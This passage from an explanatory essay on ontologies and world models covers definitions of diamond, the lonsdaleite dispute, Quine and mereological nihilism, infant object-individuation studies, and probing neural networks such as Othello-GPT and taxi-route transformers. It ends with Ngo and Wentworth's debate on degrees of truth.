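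Buyers in Mumbai and New York can agree that a stone is cubic carbon from a factory but use different words for it. A model with separate attributes for composition, crystal structure and origin can represent both definitions. But the definition by origin requires the model to include some of the stone's history. Two stones could match atom for atom even though one came from a mine and the other from a factory, so a list of their atoms at time t doesn't determine which one is a "diamond" under the Indian definition. Gem laboratories can usually tell mined and factory-made stones apart by their growth patterns and impurities, but these are only evidence of origin.

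The definition by origin also makes the reassembled stone harder to classify. A mined diamond is still natural if it is the same stone after the machine has rebuilt it, but if it is a new stone, the machine made it, and an Indian jeweller would have to label it as laboratory-created. Under the American definition, it is a diamond either way.

### The dispute over hexagonal diamond

So far, everyone has assumed that a diamond's carbon atoms form a cubic crystal. The popular definition requires only that each carbon atom bond to four others.

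One can think of diamond as a stack of identical, slightly puckered sheets of carbon. In ordinary diamond, each sheet is shifted relative to the one below it, and the pattern repeats every three sheets (ABCABC). If the pattern repeats every two sheets (ABAB), each atom still bonds to four others, but the crystal is hexagonal instead of cubic. In 1967, mineralogists reported this structure in grains from the Canyon Diablo meteorite, which struck Arizona, and named the mineral lonsdaleite. They thought the shock of impact had formed it from graphite. Their main evidence came from X-ray diffraction, which uses the angles at which a crystal scatters X-rays to measure the distances between its layers of atoms. The grains showed the distances typical of cubic diamond, plus others that a hexagonal crystal would explain.

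In *Lonsdaleite is faulted and twinned cubic diamond* (2014), Németh, Garvie and colleagues argued that no such material existed. They pointed out that the extra peaks were always broad and poorly resolved, and that every attempt at synthesis had also produced cubic diamond, graphite or both. They examined grains from the meteorite with an electron microscope that could resolve details of 0.08 nanometres. For comparison, they pressed graphite at about 190,000 times atmospheric pressure and 2,200 °C, conditions under which others had reported hexagonal diamond.

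In both samples, Németh and colleagues saw cubic diamond full of defects. Some were stacking faults, where a sheet of atoms is out of sequence, and others were twins, where the crystal continues as a mirror image of itself. In the meteorite grains, the twins divided the crystal into regions only one to three nanometres wide. They showed that the distances between atoms on either side of these defects match those attributed to lonsdaleite. They found no separate grain of lonsdaleite in either sample.

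This is strong evidence about those two samples. The wider conclusion, that lonsdaleite "does not exist as a discrete material", depended on nobody having produced better evidence elsewhere and on how much hexagonal stacking counts as a piece of hexagonal diamond. A single stacking fault puts a few sheets into the ABAB pattern, but few people would call that a crystal of another substance. In 2015 a quantitative analysis of lonsdaleite's diffraction data found about equal amounts of cubic and hexagonal stacking, which led to the proposal to call the material "stacking disordered diamond". *Canyon Diablo lonsdaleite is a nanocomposite containing c/h stacking disordered diamond* similarly describes the meteorite grains as a composite dominated by mixed stacking on a scale below one nanometre.

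Laboratory experiments produced evidence to the contrary. In 2016 and 2017, researchers who took X-ray measurements during shock experiments found strong signs of relatively pure lonsdaleite. In 2025, Chinese scientists reported making it in bulk and measured its hardness at about 114 gigapascals along one direction of the crystal and 106 across it. That measurement requires a solid piece of the material, which Németh and colleagues had said nobody could make.

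The 2025 result undermines the general claim that hexagonal diamond cannot exist as a separate material, but it doesn't show that the meteorite contains any. Nor would a bulk sample made in a press establish that hexagonal diamond is a mineral, because mineralogists require a natural origin. Microscopes can show how the sheets are stacked, but researchers have to choose whether the name "lonsdaleite" refers to the specimen or the structure. If it means whatever is in the Canyon Diablo grains, lonsdaleite exists and is mostly a disordered mixture. If it means carbon with ABAB stacking throughout, the purest known samples come from laboratories, and the grains first given the name may not qualify.

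The definitions now give different answers about what might be in the box:

| Object in the box | Carbon atoms that each bond to four others | FTC definition before 2018 | FTC definition since 2018 | "Diamond" used alone in India |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mined cubic diamond | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Laboratory-grown cubic diamond | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Laboratory-made hexagonal diamond | Yes | No | No | No |
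| Cubic zirconia | No | No | No | No |

An agent built to maximize diamond by the four-bond definition would value the third row as much as the first. The definition is precise enough, but it doesn't quite match what jewellers sell as diamond.

### What the claim says there is

Any of these definitions can fill in Diamond(x), but the claim still requires there to be an x. In "On What There Is" (1948), the American philosopher W. V. Quine proposed a way to determine what a theory requires to exist. He argued that a theory is committed to exactly the things its variables must range over for its claims to be true. To apply this criterion, one rewrites the theory in logical notation and then looks at expressions such as "for some x".

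The formula "for some x, Diamond(x) and In(x, b)" is true only if the values of x include at least one diamond, so anyone who affirms it is committed to the existence of diamonds. The name b also commits them to the existence of the box, which becomes explicit if they replace the name with a description, as Quine recommended, and write "for some y, y is the box on the table". The formula doesn't commit them to a further object called diamondhood, or to containment as a thing, because "Diamond" and "In" don't stand in the place of a variable. By contrast, "there is a colour that both stones share" does commit its speaker to the existence of colours, unless the speaker can rephrase it.

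Quine's criterion thus gives a shorter list than the ontology of a world model as defined here, which also includes kinds, properties and relations. To make the claim, a model needs a way to apply the word "diamond", but according to Quine it doesn't need an extra object for the word to name.

One of Quine's aims was to solve an old puzzle about denial. If someone says truly that Pegasus does not exist, it can seem that there must be some Pegasus for the statement to be about. Putting the statement in logical form removes this apparent need. "There is no diamond in the box" means that no x is both a diamond and in b, so a model can represent it as true without a record of a missing diamond.

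The criterion identifies what must exist for a theory to be true. Quine insisted that whether the theory is true is a separate question. He also allowed people to avoid a commitment by paraphrasing the sentence so that the unwanted objects are no longer among the values of its variables.

### Atoms arranged diamond-wise

Some philosophers use paraphrase to avoid positing diamonds. In *Ontological Realism*, Sider (2009) traces the recent debate to a question that Peter van Inwagen asked in 1987: what has to happen to some objects for them to compose a further object? Some answer that any objects compose something, even the coins in a pocket together with the Eiffel Tower. Others require the objects to be fastened together. Mereological nihilists answer that nothing ever composes anything, so there are only simples, which are things without parts, presumably subatomic particles. Van Inwagen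 makes an exception for living things, but it doesn't cover diamonds.

Nihilists don't expect an empty-looking jeweller's window. Where other people say there is a table, they say there are simples "arranged tablewise", to use van Inwagen's term. A nihilist would rewrite the claim about the box in a similar way, with variables that stand for several things at once:

for some xs and some ys, the xs are arranged diamond-wise, the ys are arranged box-wise, and the xs are inside the ys.

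To match the original claim, the ys must also be the particles that make up the box the speaker is pointing at. Strictly, even "atoms arranged diamond-wise" is shorthand, because atoms have parts.

Defining "diamond" as "a collection of atoms arranged diamond-wise" doesn't show that anyone who admits the atoms has admitted the diamond, if Sider is right about the same argument for tables. He finds that it fails on every reading of "collection". If a collection is a whole with the atoms as its parts, the nihilist denies that there is one. If it is a mathematical set, the definition is wrong, because people who believe in tables don't think that a table is a set. If "collection" merely refers to the atoms, the definition becomes "x is a table if and only if x is simples arranged tablewise", which equates one thing with many and isn't grammatical. The remaining option is to define the entire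 sentence "there exist tables" as "there exist particles arranged tablewise", which works but gives no meaning to the word "table".

If the variables in the atom model of the box range only over single atoms, no definition of Diamond(x) will make the original formula true, since no single atom is a diamond. A programmer can add groups of atoms as objects, and then the model contains diamonds in Quine's sense. Or the programmer can keep single atoms as the only objects and translate whole sentences about diamonds into sentences about atoms. Either method gives the right answer about the box.

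If "arranged diamond-wise" is defined correctly, the paraphrase is true in exactly the states where a believer in diamonds would affirm the original sentence. It distinguishes diamond from zirconia and supports the same predictions about how the object behaves in a furnace or under light. It also preserves simple inferences, such as from "there is a diamond in the box" to "the box isn't empty".

Paraphrase can't preserve every count. Sider asks how many things there are in a world with exactly two simples. A nihilist answers two, while someone who thinks the two compose a third thing answers at least three. No paraphrase of "diamond" or "table" removes that disagreement, because "there are at least three things" contains neither word. Whether such a disagreement has a correct answer is a question about ontologies in general. A nihilist can still say that the box contains "exactly two diamonds",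 meaning two separate lots of atoms, but must reject what others say about the total number of objects inside.

The paraphrases also become cumbersome. "Most of the diamonds in the box are scratched" compares one number of diamonds with another, so its paraphrase has to count groups of atoms without treating each group as an object, which requires a more complicated logic than the original. "Arranged box-wise" needs a definition that doesn't mention boxes, which is harder to give than one for diamond. A program that implemented the paraphrase literally would also have to track about 10^22 atoms to follow one stone across a table.

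If a cutter chips a diamond, most people would say that the same diamond is now slightly smaller. But fewer atoms are arranged diamond-wise after the cut than before it, so they are not the same collection of atoms. A nihilist who wants to keep "the diamond that was in the box yesterday is still there" therefore also needs a rule for which collections of atoms count as continuing one another over time. That rule would have to settle the same cases of chipping, replacement and reassembly that trouble people who believe in diamonds.

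## Testing which distinctions a mind or a network draws

Babies also have to work out how many things there are and whether the thing they see now is the one they saw before. They can't tell anyone how they do it, so psychologists infer it from where they look. Babies tend to look longer at an event they didn't expect. An experimenter can therefore stage a scene with two possible endings, one of which should surprise babies only if they draw a certain distinction, and time how long they look at each.

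### A duck and a ball behind a screen

Xu and Carey (1996), in *Infants' Metaphysics*, used this method to test whether infants use kinds such as "duck" and "ball" to count objects. A hidden experimenter lowered a screen onto a small puppet stage, with two toys out of sight behind it. A toy duck came out on one side of the screen and went back, and then a ball did the same on the other side. This happened several times, and the infants never saw the two toys together. An adult would still expect at least two objects behind the screen, because ducks don't turn into balls. The experimenter then turned the screen aside to reveal either both toys or only one.

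Infants like looking at two toys more than at one, whatever they expect. Xu and Carey therefore also measured how long the infants looked at one or two objects when nothing had come out from behind the screen beforehand. An infant who expects two toys should show a weaker preference for two than in this baseline, because the ending with one toy is now surprising. To compare ages, they used balls, bottles, cups and books, which parents said their infants knew well, and tested 16 infants in each group. The average looking times, in seconds, were:

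| Age | Baseline, one object | Baseline, two objects | Test, one object | Test, two objects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 months | 6.6 | 9.1 | 6.9 | 10.7 |
| 12 months | 8.1 | 11.5 | 8.7 | 7.7 |

In the baseline, 12 of the 16 infants in each group looked longer at two objects. In the test, 13 of the younger infants looked longer at two objects, but only 4 of the older ones did.

The 10-month-olds did better when they could rely on where the objects had been. In one experiment, infants who first saw both toys at once lost their preference for two, and looked at each ending for just under seven seconds. Another experiment used two screens with a gap between them, and nothing ever crossed the gap. A single object would have to cross the gap to get from one screen to the other, and these infants looked longer at one object (9.3 seconds) than at two (7.5 seconds).

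The 10-month-olds had noticed the difference between the toys. Xu and Carey left each toy in view twice and timed how long the infants looked. Infants who saw a duck every time soon looked less, while infants who saw a duck and a ball in turn did not. They could tell a duck from a ball without concluding that there were two things behind the screen. In the notation used for the box, they represented that some x looks like a duck and some y looks like a ball, but apparently not that x ≠ y.

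Xu and Carey suggest that infants begin with one very general kind, *object*, whose members they count by position and path. On this view, infants acquire kinds such as ball and bottle around their first birthday, though Xu and Carey concede that their 12-month-olds may have relied on shape alone. Infants begin to understand nouns at about the same age. According to their parents, 13 of 23 infants aged 10 months understood at most one of the words "ball", "bottle", "cup" and "book", compared with 2 of 13 infants aged 12 months. Much else changes in those two months, so the comparison can't show that infants acquire the kinds by learning the words. A later experiment by Xu is better evidence. Lin, Stavans and colleagues (2024), in *Infants Can Use Temporary or Scant Categorical Information to Individuate Objects*, report that in her experiment even 9-month-olds expected two toys if the experimenter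 named each one ("a duck", "a ball") as it came out.

The age difference also appears when researchers measure searching instead of looking time. In *Bases for object individuation in infancy*, Van de Walle and colleagues (2000) let infants reach into an opaque box and measured how persistently they searched for an object they had not yet retrieved. When only the objects' properties or kinds indicated that there were two, 12-month-olds kept searching and 10-month-olds did not.

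### Younger infants in easier tasks

Wilcox and Baillargeon (1998), in *Object Individuation in Infancy*, objected that the screen task requires more than working out how many objects there are. The infant also has to remember an event that involved a screen and compare it with a different scene that has no screen. They called this event mapping, and contrasted it with event monitoring, in which the infant only has to notice whether successive parts of a single event fit together. In their monitoring task, infants of 7.5 months gave evidence of using the objects' features to tell which objects were involved. Infants of 9.5 months could also pass a mapping task if the event was extremely simple. Wilcox (1999), in *Object individuation*, reports success with monitoring at 4.5 months.

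Small changes to the procedure can affect whether infants notice that an object is missing. In one study that Lin and colleagues review, a ball and a block came out in turn from behind a screen, which then dropped to reveal a transparent panel with only the ball behind it. Infants of 9.5 months noticed that something was wrong, but only when the panel was there. With the panel, they may have taken the first event to be still going on, because the ball was still behind something. Infants also do well if one object stays in view. If a block goes behind the screen, a ball comes out at the other side and stops there, and the screen drops to reveal no block, infants younger than 10 months look longer than they otherwise would.

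When infants fail the original task, they don't seem to hesitate between one object and two. In another experiment that Lin and colleagues describe, 12-month-olds saw two red cups in turn, one with yellow stripes and one with green dots. They showed no surprise whether the screen dropped to reveal one cup or none. Infants who had seen the same cup on both sides did expect to find a cup.

Researchers have proposed three accounts of this pattern. Xu and Carey's kind account is that infants need to assign the objects to different kinds before they can tell that there are two, except in undemanding tasks. The mapping account is that infants count correctly from features but have trouble carrying the result over to the next event. Neither of these explains very well why infants who fail should accept an empty stage, because if they thought there was at least one cup, they should notice that it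 was gone.

Lin and colleagues defend a third account, with two cognitive systems. One keeps a temporary file on each object and distinguishes objects only by category labels or broad differences of place, such as behind the screen or beside it. The other is used to reason about physical events and also draws on size, shape, pattern and colour, once the infant has learned that they matter. This second system guides the infant's expectations during an event. When the event ends, the infant can store it in memory only if both systems produce the same count of objects. For the two cups, one system produces a count of one and the other a count of two, so the infant stores nothing and has no expectation about the next scene.

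This account predicts that any contrasting label should help, even one that doesn't name a kind. To test it, Lin and colleagues showed 14-month-olds two cylinders that differed only in colour and pattern. One cylinder rested on a base, and the other held a base up. The cylinders then came out one at a time from behind a screen, and the infants expected to find two. The label "formerly a support" describes something that happened to a cylinder and hardly names a kind of thing. In a second experiment, 9-month-olds succeeded with a block and a cylinder after only seeing stationary groups of objects with similar shapes. Each experiment tested 96 infants.

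The result with the cylinders is strong evidence against the claim that infants need permanent kinds to pass. It is weaker evidence for two separate systems, since a single memory that stores labels more easily than lists of features might produce the same behaviour. Either way, 10-month-olds' failure in the original task doesn't show that they can't use features to distinguish one object from two. Baillargeon, Stavans and colleagues (2012), in *Object Individuation and Physical Reasoning in Infancy*, conclude that infants often realize there are two objects and fail the test anyway; an infant can draw a distinction while watching one event and be unable to use it in the next.

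### Reading a board out of a network

A neural network turns an input into an output through layers of simple numerical operations, and training adjusts the numbers that control those operations. Anyone with access to the network can record every intermediate result, or activation, but it is hard to tell what the activations represent. To investigate this, researchers usually train a small program, called a probe, to predict some fact from the activations, such as whether a square on a game board is empty.

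The best-known early example is Othello-GPT, from 2022. Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a transformer, the type of network behind most chatbots, to predict the next move in the board game Othello. Two players take turns placing black and white discs on an 8-by-8 board, and each move flips any of the opponent's discs that lie in a line between the new disc and another of the player's own. The network received only lists of moves, without the rules or any view of the board.

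Li and colleagues then trained probes to read from the activations whether each square was black, white or empty. Linear probes, which multiply each activation by a fixed weight and add up the results, were wrong about more than a fifth of the squares. Probes with an additional layer of computation were wrong about fewer than 2% in the best case. A powerful probe might compute part of the answer itself, so the researchers also edited the activations until the probe read one square differently. The network's predicted moves changed to suit the edited board, which is good evidence that the network used the information the probe had found.

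In 2023 Neel Nanda and colleagues found that a linear probe could read the board very accurately after all if its categories were "mine", "yours" and "empty" instead of "black", "white" and "empty". A disc is "mine" if it belongs to the player whose turn it is.

A short calculation shows why this choice of categories can matter so much. Let m be 1 if a disc belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Let t be 1 if black is about to move and −1 if white is. The disc is black when m and t are equal and white when they differ. Suppose that the activations encode only m and t. A linear probe for colour then needs weights a, b and c that make am + bt + c positive for every black disc and negative for every white one. The two ways for a disc to be black require

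a + b + c > 0 and −a − b + c > 0,

and adding these gives 2c > 0. The two ways for it to be white require

a − b + c < 0 and −a + b + c < 0,

and adding these gives 2c < 0. No weights can satisfy both conditions, even though m and t together determine the colour.

Given whose turn it is, "mine" and "yours" draw exactly the same distinctions as "black" and "white", but the two vocabularies differ in how easily a network can use them. Othello has the same rules for both players, so a network that represents "mine" and "yours" can learn one rule for legal moves, while a network that represents "black" and "white" would need two, or some way of switching between them. A probe can therefore fail because it uses the wrong categories. If a linear probe finds no trace of "diamond" in a network trained on videos of boxes, the network may still distinguish diamonds from zirconias in other terms.

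Michael, Botha and Tenney (2020), in *Asking without Telling*, tried to avoid this problem by letting a probe form its own categories. They gave it a yes-or-no task, such as deciding whether a phrase names an entity like a person, place or date. Internally, the probe had 32 classes, and membership of any of them counted as "yes":

P(yes | x) = σ(log Σᵢ exp(Wᵢ · x)).

Here x is the network's representation of the phrase, Wᵢ is the set of weights for class i, and σ converts a score into a probability. Training rewarded the probe for answering correctly, using many classes overall, and assigning each phrase clearly to one class. No labels specified which classes it should form.

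Michael and colleagues applied this to the language networks ELMo and BERT. ELMo's representations produced a clear class of people. BERT's grouped people with countries and nationalities, but clearly separated dates and organizations. For both networks, the probe grouped numbers up to about seven with words such as "third" and kept them apart from larger numbers. An ordinary probe trained on human labels recovered those labels fairly well from BERT, so BERT's activations contain much of the information in the standard categories. The groups that emerge without labels may better indicate which differences are prominent, but they still depend partly on the probe. Without the two extra rewards, the probe used the equivalent of fewer than three equally common classes for BERT, instead of seven.

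### Testing a network by what it allows next

Researchers can also test a network from the outside, as psychologists do with infants. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa, Chen and colleagues, 2024) presents a method for worlds with a finite number of states and fixed rules about which steps each state allows and where they lead. The method relies on the Myhill–Nerode theorem, which implies that if the description of such a world contains no redundant states, then for any two different states, some sequence of steps is possible from one but not the other. A network that represents the states correctly should therefore pass two tests. It should allow the same continuations after two sequences that lead to the same state. After two sequences that lead to different states, the continuations it allows should differ exactly where those the states allow differ.

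Checking only the next step is much less informative than checking longer sequences. Vafa and colleagues illustrate this with a version of Connect-4 in which players drop discs into seven columns until the board is full. A program that always gives each column a probability of one in seven represents nothing about the board. But if each column has room for 1,000 discs, the program predicts a legal move in more than 99% of states, because a column is rarely full. Showing that it ignores the board requires sequences long enough to fill a column.

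For a more realistic test, the researchers took the start and end points of taxi rides in Manhattan and turned them into routes. Each route listed an origin, a destination and a series of compass directions. The street map had 4,580 intersections and 9,846 streets. A state consists of the current intersection and the destination, so there are about 21 million states. The researchers trained one transformer on shortest paths, one on shortest paths with the street lengths varied to imitate traffic, and one on random walks. The training sets ranged from 2.9 million to 91 million routes.

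All three networks seemed to have learned the map. Between 96% and 99% of the routes they produced for new pairs of places were valid, and 97% of those from the shortest-path network were the shortest possible. The stricter tests gave a different picture (a perfect score is 1):

| Training routes | Next turn is legal | Probe finds the intersection | Same state treated alike | Different states told apart: precision | Different states told apart: recall |
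|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.91 | 0.10 | 0.35 | 0.20 |
| Varied shortest paths | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.05 | 0.37 | 0.24 |
| Random walks | 1.00 | 0.99 | 0.50 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

Precision is the share of the differences the network draws that are real, and recall is the share of real differences that it draws. The shortest-path network's score of 0.10 means that when two routes led to the same state, it allowed the same continuations after both only about a tenth of the time.

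The random-walk network distinguished different states almost perfectly but failed half of the tests that compared two routes to the same state. These tests penalize a network only if it allows different continuations after the two routes, so keeping a record of how the taxi reached an intersection is harmless if it doesn't affect which turns the network allows next. The valid continuations are the same on both visits, so if the network allows different ones, it is wrong about at least one visit. A probe could read the current intersection from this network 99% of the time, but the network did not use that information consistently.

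These errors affected how well the networks handled detours. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the turns with the legal turn that the network ranked lowest, the shortest-path network's share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. When they replaced 10%, it fell to 6%. The random-walk network was much more robust, with 51% of its routes still valid when they replaced 75% of the turns.

They also reconstructed the map that the random-walk network's routes implied, adding a false street only when a route could not fit the real ones. The reconstructed map had streets that ran in impossible directions and flyovers above other streets. When the researchers inserted random errors into valid routes at the network's error rate, the resulting map was much closer to the real one, so occasional errors don't account for the false streets.

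Othello-GPT did better on these tests when it was trained on artificial games. That version scored well on both and produced nearly perfect games despite detours. A version trained on championship games did badly on both, although the two had looked similar on ordinary tests. Good players avoid most legal moves, so championship games contain few examples of what happens after a strange one. Random walks through Manhattan may have helped the taxi network by supplying such examples.

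Vafa and colleagues also tested eight language models on puzzles about the seating of three people. GPT-4 solved every fully specified puzzle. But when two sets of clues left the same arrangements open, it usually gave different answers about which further clues were possible. It scored 0.21 for consistency on this test, and the best model scored 0.53. These models date from 2024 or earlier, so the scores are a poor guide to newer ones, but they show that a system can solve fully specified puzzles perfectly without consistently tracking which arrangements remain possible.

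### Accurate orbits without forces

Planets in orbit don't have a finite list of states. For such cases, *What Has a Foundation Model Found?* (2025), by Vafa and other colleagues, introduced a test called an inductive bias probe. An inductive bias is a tendency to generalize in one way instead of another. The researchers give a trained network a small amount of data for a new task and observe how it generalizes to other cases. Many rules fit a few data points, so the rule the network ends up with depends on which cases it already treats as similar.

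They trained a network to predict the paths of planets and then used the force on a planet as the new task. Newton's law gives this force as

F = G m₁m₂ / r²,

where m₁ and m₂ are the masses of the planet and its star, r is the distance between them and G is a constant. If the network represents orbits in Newton's terms, it should generalize accordingly. For example, the force it predicts should fall to a quarter when the distance doubles. To find out which law the predictions followed, the researchers used symbolic regression, a method that searches for a formula that fits a set of numbers.

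The network predicted the planets' paths very accurately, but the formula for its forces was nonsensical. *From Kepler to Newton* (2026) reports that forces did not emerge in the transformer's internal representations, even at the scale of GPT-2 and with as many as 20 billion tokens (units of input) of training data. This matters in practice because, according to *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, networks that do better on inductive bias probes also do better when researchers adapt them to new tasks that depend on the same underlying world.

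Orbits can be predicted without reference to forces. Kepler described planetary orbits as ellipses decades before Newton explained them by gravity, and someone who fits an ellipse to a planet's past positions can predict where it will go next. The force on a planet is also hard to infer from its path, because a planet much lighter than its star follows almost the same orbit whatever its mass, although the force is proportional to that mass. A network could therefore treat light and heavy planets alike and still predict their paths. This might explain a force formula with the wrong factor for mass, but hardly one that makes no physical sense.

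*From Kepler to Newton* examines why the forces did not emerge, and argues that a transformer's inductive biases guide which world model it learns. If that is right, the failure is evidence about a particular way of building and training networks, and a network built or trained differently might still learn forces from orbits.

### Whether a network has an ontology at all

All of these tests assume that a network has a set of distinctions to find. Köhler and Neuhaus (2024), in *The Mercurial Top-Level Ontology of Large Language Models*, deny that a language model has an ontology in any of the usual senses. It doesn't contain a written specification, even if its training data included some. It has no access to reality beyond its training texts. They argue that its answers are also too inconsistent to express a single conceptualization. In one conversation, ChatGPT 3.5, the model they studied,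 generated the claim that national flags have both physical and abstract characteristics, then classified a flag as physical and not abstract.

When Köhler and Neuhaus asked ChatGPT directly about its most general categories, it produced categories from the philosophical literature, which were not necessarily those its other answers relied on. Indirect questions, such as how a monkey differs from a hammer, worked better. They kept only the categories that recurred when they varied the wording, and arrived at a fairly stable core that included concrete and abstract entities, objects and occurrences, and living and non-living things. They attribute this ontology to the model's texts rather than to the model. By their definition, a text is committed to a category of things if it logically entails that such things exist, which is close to Quine's criterion.

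Their argument gives a good reason not to take a model's description of its own categories at face value, but it is less convincing about what the model represents internally. Othello-GPT saw only lists of moves, yet it represented the board. Contradictory answers about flags show that a model doesn't apply the words "physical" and "abstract" consistently, but many people would also struggle to say whether a flag is abstract, and we don't conclude that they have no concepts. Interviews alone can't establish whether the model's activations contain a consistent set of distinctions.

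Some writers on AI alignment doubt more generally that a mind divides clearly into a part that describes the world and a part that reasons about it. In this two-stage picture, an ontology O turns the input x into a description in terms of objects and categories, and a reasoner R uses the description to choose an output, so the whole system computes F(x) = R(O(x)). The picture is common, and it comes largely from how human thought seems from the inside. In a neural network, early layers may detect simple patterns and later layers more complex ones, with no point at which describing stops and reasoning begins. Or there may be too many such points, since one could cut the network after any layer, call everything before the cut O and everything after it R, and get a different ontology each time.

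One theorem addresses this doubt, but real networks do not meet its conditions. It shows that if a system stores what it learns in a separate model, keeps as little information as possible, and still performs optimally on a sufficiently varied set of tasks, the model must contain the equivalent of the correct probabilities for the states of the world. Ordinary training adjusts every layer of a network, including those that choose the output, so no part of the network is a separate model. Real networks are also not trained on such a varied set of tasks. Grimm and colleagues' guarantee for value-equivalent models requires similar variety.

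An ontology can be the way a system factors its model, meaning which parts of the world it represents with separate variables and how it combines them. It doesn't have to be a separate stage of reasoning. Even a light sensor that switches its output at a certain brightness distinguishes light from dark, though it has no reasoning stage. By this standard nearly every system has some ontology, so saying that a network has one is not very informative without specifying which variables it has and how consistently it uses them.

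Li and colleagues' edits to Othello-GPT are evidence of factoring in this sense, because changing one square also changed the predicted moves that depended on it. A similar experiment could test a network that predicts what will happen to the stone in the box. If the network has a variable for the kind of stone, changing it from "diamond" to "zirconia" should change the predictions about the furnace, the scale and the price together. If each prediction needs a separate edit, the network may distinguish the two stones in every situation without having a single variable for the kind of stone.

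## Whether a claim can be judged apart from a model

Even if a person or a network keeps perfect track of what is in a box, whether it is true that the box contains a diamond may depend on who is asking and why.

In *The purpose of meaning*, on the website Meaningness, the former AI researcher David Chapman retells a story from Terry Winograd and Fernando Flores. Someone asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator, and a friend says yes. The first person can't see any and asks where it is. The friend explains that it's in the cells of the eggplant.

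Chapman thinks "yes" is the wrong answer to a thirsty person who asks whether there is any water in the refrigerator when the only water is inside an eggplant, even if it is technically true. In a biochemistry lab, the same answer could be a useful warning to someone storing a chemical that traces of water would spoil, because an eggplant gives off a little vapour. If the refrigerator contains only lemonade, a friend might reasonably say yes to someone who just wants a drink.

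The same thing can happen with diamonds. Imagine three people who each ask whether there is any diamond in the box. A customer wants a stone for a ring. A cook wants to sharpen a ceramic knife, which takes a diamond abrasive. A stage manager needs a prop that will glitter from the back row. The helpful answers depend on what the box contains:

| Person asking | Box holds a nail file coated with diamond grit | Box holds a cubic zirconia |
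|---|---|---|
| Customer | No | No |
| Cook | Yes | No |
| Stage manager | No | Yes |

Each of them has a different set of states in mind. A good model of the box could represent all three sets exactly, but the words alone don't determine which set to check.

Chapman doubts that we could fix this by listing the senses of "water" or "diamond" and asking which one the speaker meant. He thinks such a list would probably never be complete, since the lemonade was an acceptable answer without being water in any standard sense. Elsewhere on Meaningness, he also argues that each sense remains vague. He defines a fruit, in the botanical sense, as a seed-bearing structure that is part of a flowering plant, and then asks about seedless bananas and picked eggplants. He concludes that a better definition wouldn't help, because the world contains no sharp line between eggplants and everything else.

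Diamonds have a sharper chemical definition than eggplants, but the same problem arises with size. Adamantane is a molecule whose ten carbon atoms are arranged as in diamond, but chemists don't call it a diamond. A one-carat stone clearly is one, and nothing in chemistry determines at what size between the two an object becomes a diamond.

### Ngo's argument for degrees of truth

In *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, the AI researcher Richard Ngo (2024) uses the refrigerator story to argue against Bayesian epistemology, which holds that an ideal reasoner gives each proposition a credence and uses Bayes' rule to revise it on new evidence. Ngo objects to the assumption that every proposition is either true or false, whereas many critics object to the credences or to the rule.

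"The house is large" seems more or less true depending on the size of the house. "There's a grocery store 500 metres away" may be approximately but not exactly true. "There's water in the refrigerator" can be true in one sense and false in another. Ngo suggests that such claims have fuzzy truth values, on a scale from 0 (false in almost any sense) to 1 (true in almost any sense). He admits that a single scale may oversimplify. Its lower end, for instance, would include both "there's a tiger in my house", whose negation is true, and "colorless green ideas sleep furiously", whose negation is also nonsense.

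A degree of truth differs from a credence. If someone has a credence of 0.5 that a box holds a diamond, opening the box will usually move the credence close to 0 or 1. But opening it won't settle the question if the box holds a speck of carbon on the border between a molecule and a diamond.

Ngo's best example combines a mostly true claim, "The Earth is a sphere", with an exactly true one, "Every point on the surface of a sphere is equally far from its centre". Together they imply that the Earth has no mountains, because every point on its surface would be equally far from its centre.

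Fuzzy logic alone doesn't prevent this. In the version devised by the Polish logician Jan Łukasiewicz, "if A then B" has the truth value

min(1, 1 − a + b),

where a and b are the values of A and B. If geometry makes "if the Earth is a sphere, then all points on its surface are equally far from its centre" completely true, b must be at least as large as a. Anyone who gives "the Earth is a sphere" a value of 0.9 must therefore give the denial of mountains at least 0.9 too. This supports the second half of Ngo's argument, which is that degrees of truth belong to whole models rather than to separate sentences.

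### Theories as sentences or as structures

Philosophers of science describe theories in two main ways. On the syntactic view, a theory is a set of axioms and all the sentences that follow from them. On the semantic view, it is a collection of structures in which the axioms hold, which logicians call models.

Ngo uses projective planes to illustrate the difference between the syntactic and semantic views of a theory. Projective planes have three axioms. Any two points lie on exactly one common line, any two lines meet in exactly one point, and there are four points of which no three lie on the same line. The smallest structure that satisfies these axioms has seven points and seven lines, with three points on each line. Others have 13 points, or infinitely many. On the syntactic view the theory is the three axioms, and on the semantic view it is all the structures that satisfy them.

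Ngo uses this to separate two sorts of claim about the Earth. "In the spherical model, every point on the surface is equally far from the centre" is exactly true. How well the model fits the Earth is a matter of degree, and it fits better than a flat model does. The argument about mountains fails because it treats an exact truth about the model as a truth about the planet. He adds that most models are hard to put into sentences. For example, knowing that a weight in a neural network is 0.3 doesn't let anyone conclude that something in the world has the value 0.3.

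In the discussion of *Why I'm not a Bayesian*, the commenter Kaarel objected that Ngo had conflated two meanings of "model". In logic, a model is a fixed structure that gives meaning to a language. A scientist's model is closer to an analogy with something already understood, and may include rules that no consistent structure could satisfy. Ngo later wrote that he was unsure whether bringing in mathematical logic had been a good idea.

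Abram Demski, who works on the theory of rational agents, questioned the contrast between models and propositions, since the equations in a model made of differential equations are themselves propositions. Ngo replied that propositions are fine for describing models but not complex parts of reality. He acknowledged a tension, because anyone who uses a model also accepts propositions such as "the real temperature is approximately the value of this variable". That proposition is about the world, and it seems to be plainly true or false once someone specifies how close the value must be.

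### Wentworth's reply

John Wentworth, another researcher in the theory of agents, replied to Ngo's essay that the problems were real but that fuzzy truth values did almost nothing to solve them. People interpret "There's water in the refrigerator" differently in different contexts, and a truth value of 0.6 doesn't show which interpretation applies or how listeners work that out.

For approximations, Wentworth pointed out that the error has units of distance. If the store is 520 metres away, saying that the claim "it is 500 metres away" is wrong by 20 metres is more informative than calling it 96% true. A commenter called Archimedes suggested treating the Earth similarly, by asking whether every point on its surface lies between r(1 − ε) and r(1 + ε) from the centre. With r at 6,371 km and ε at 0.004, every point does, since the range leaves about 25 km in each direction for mountains, ocean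 trenches and the equatorial bulge.

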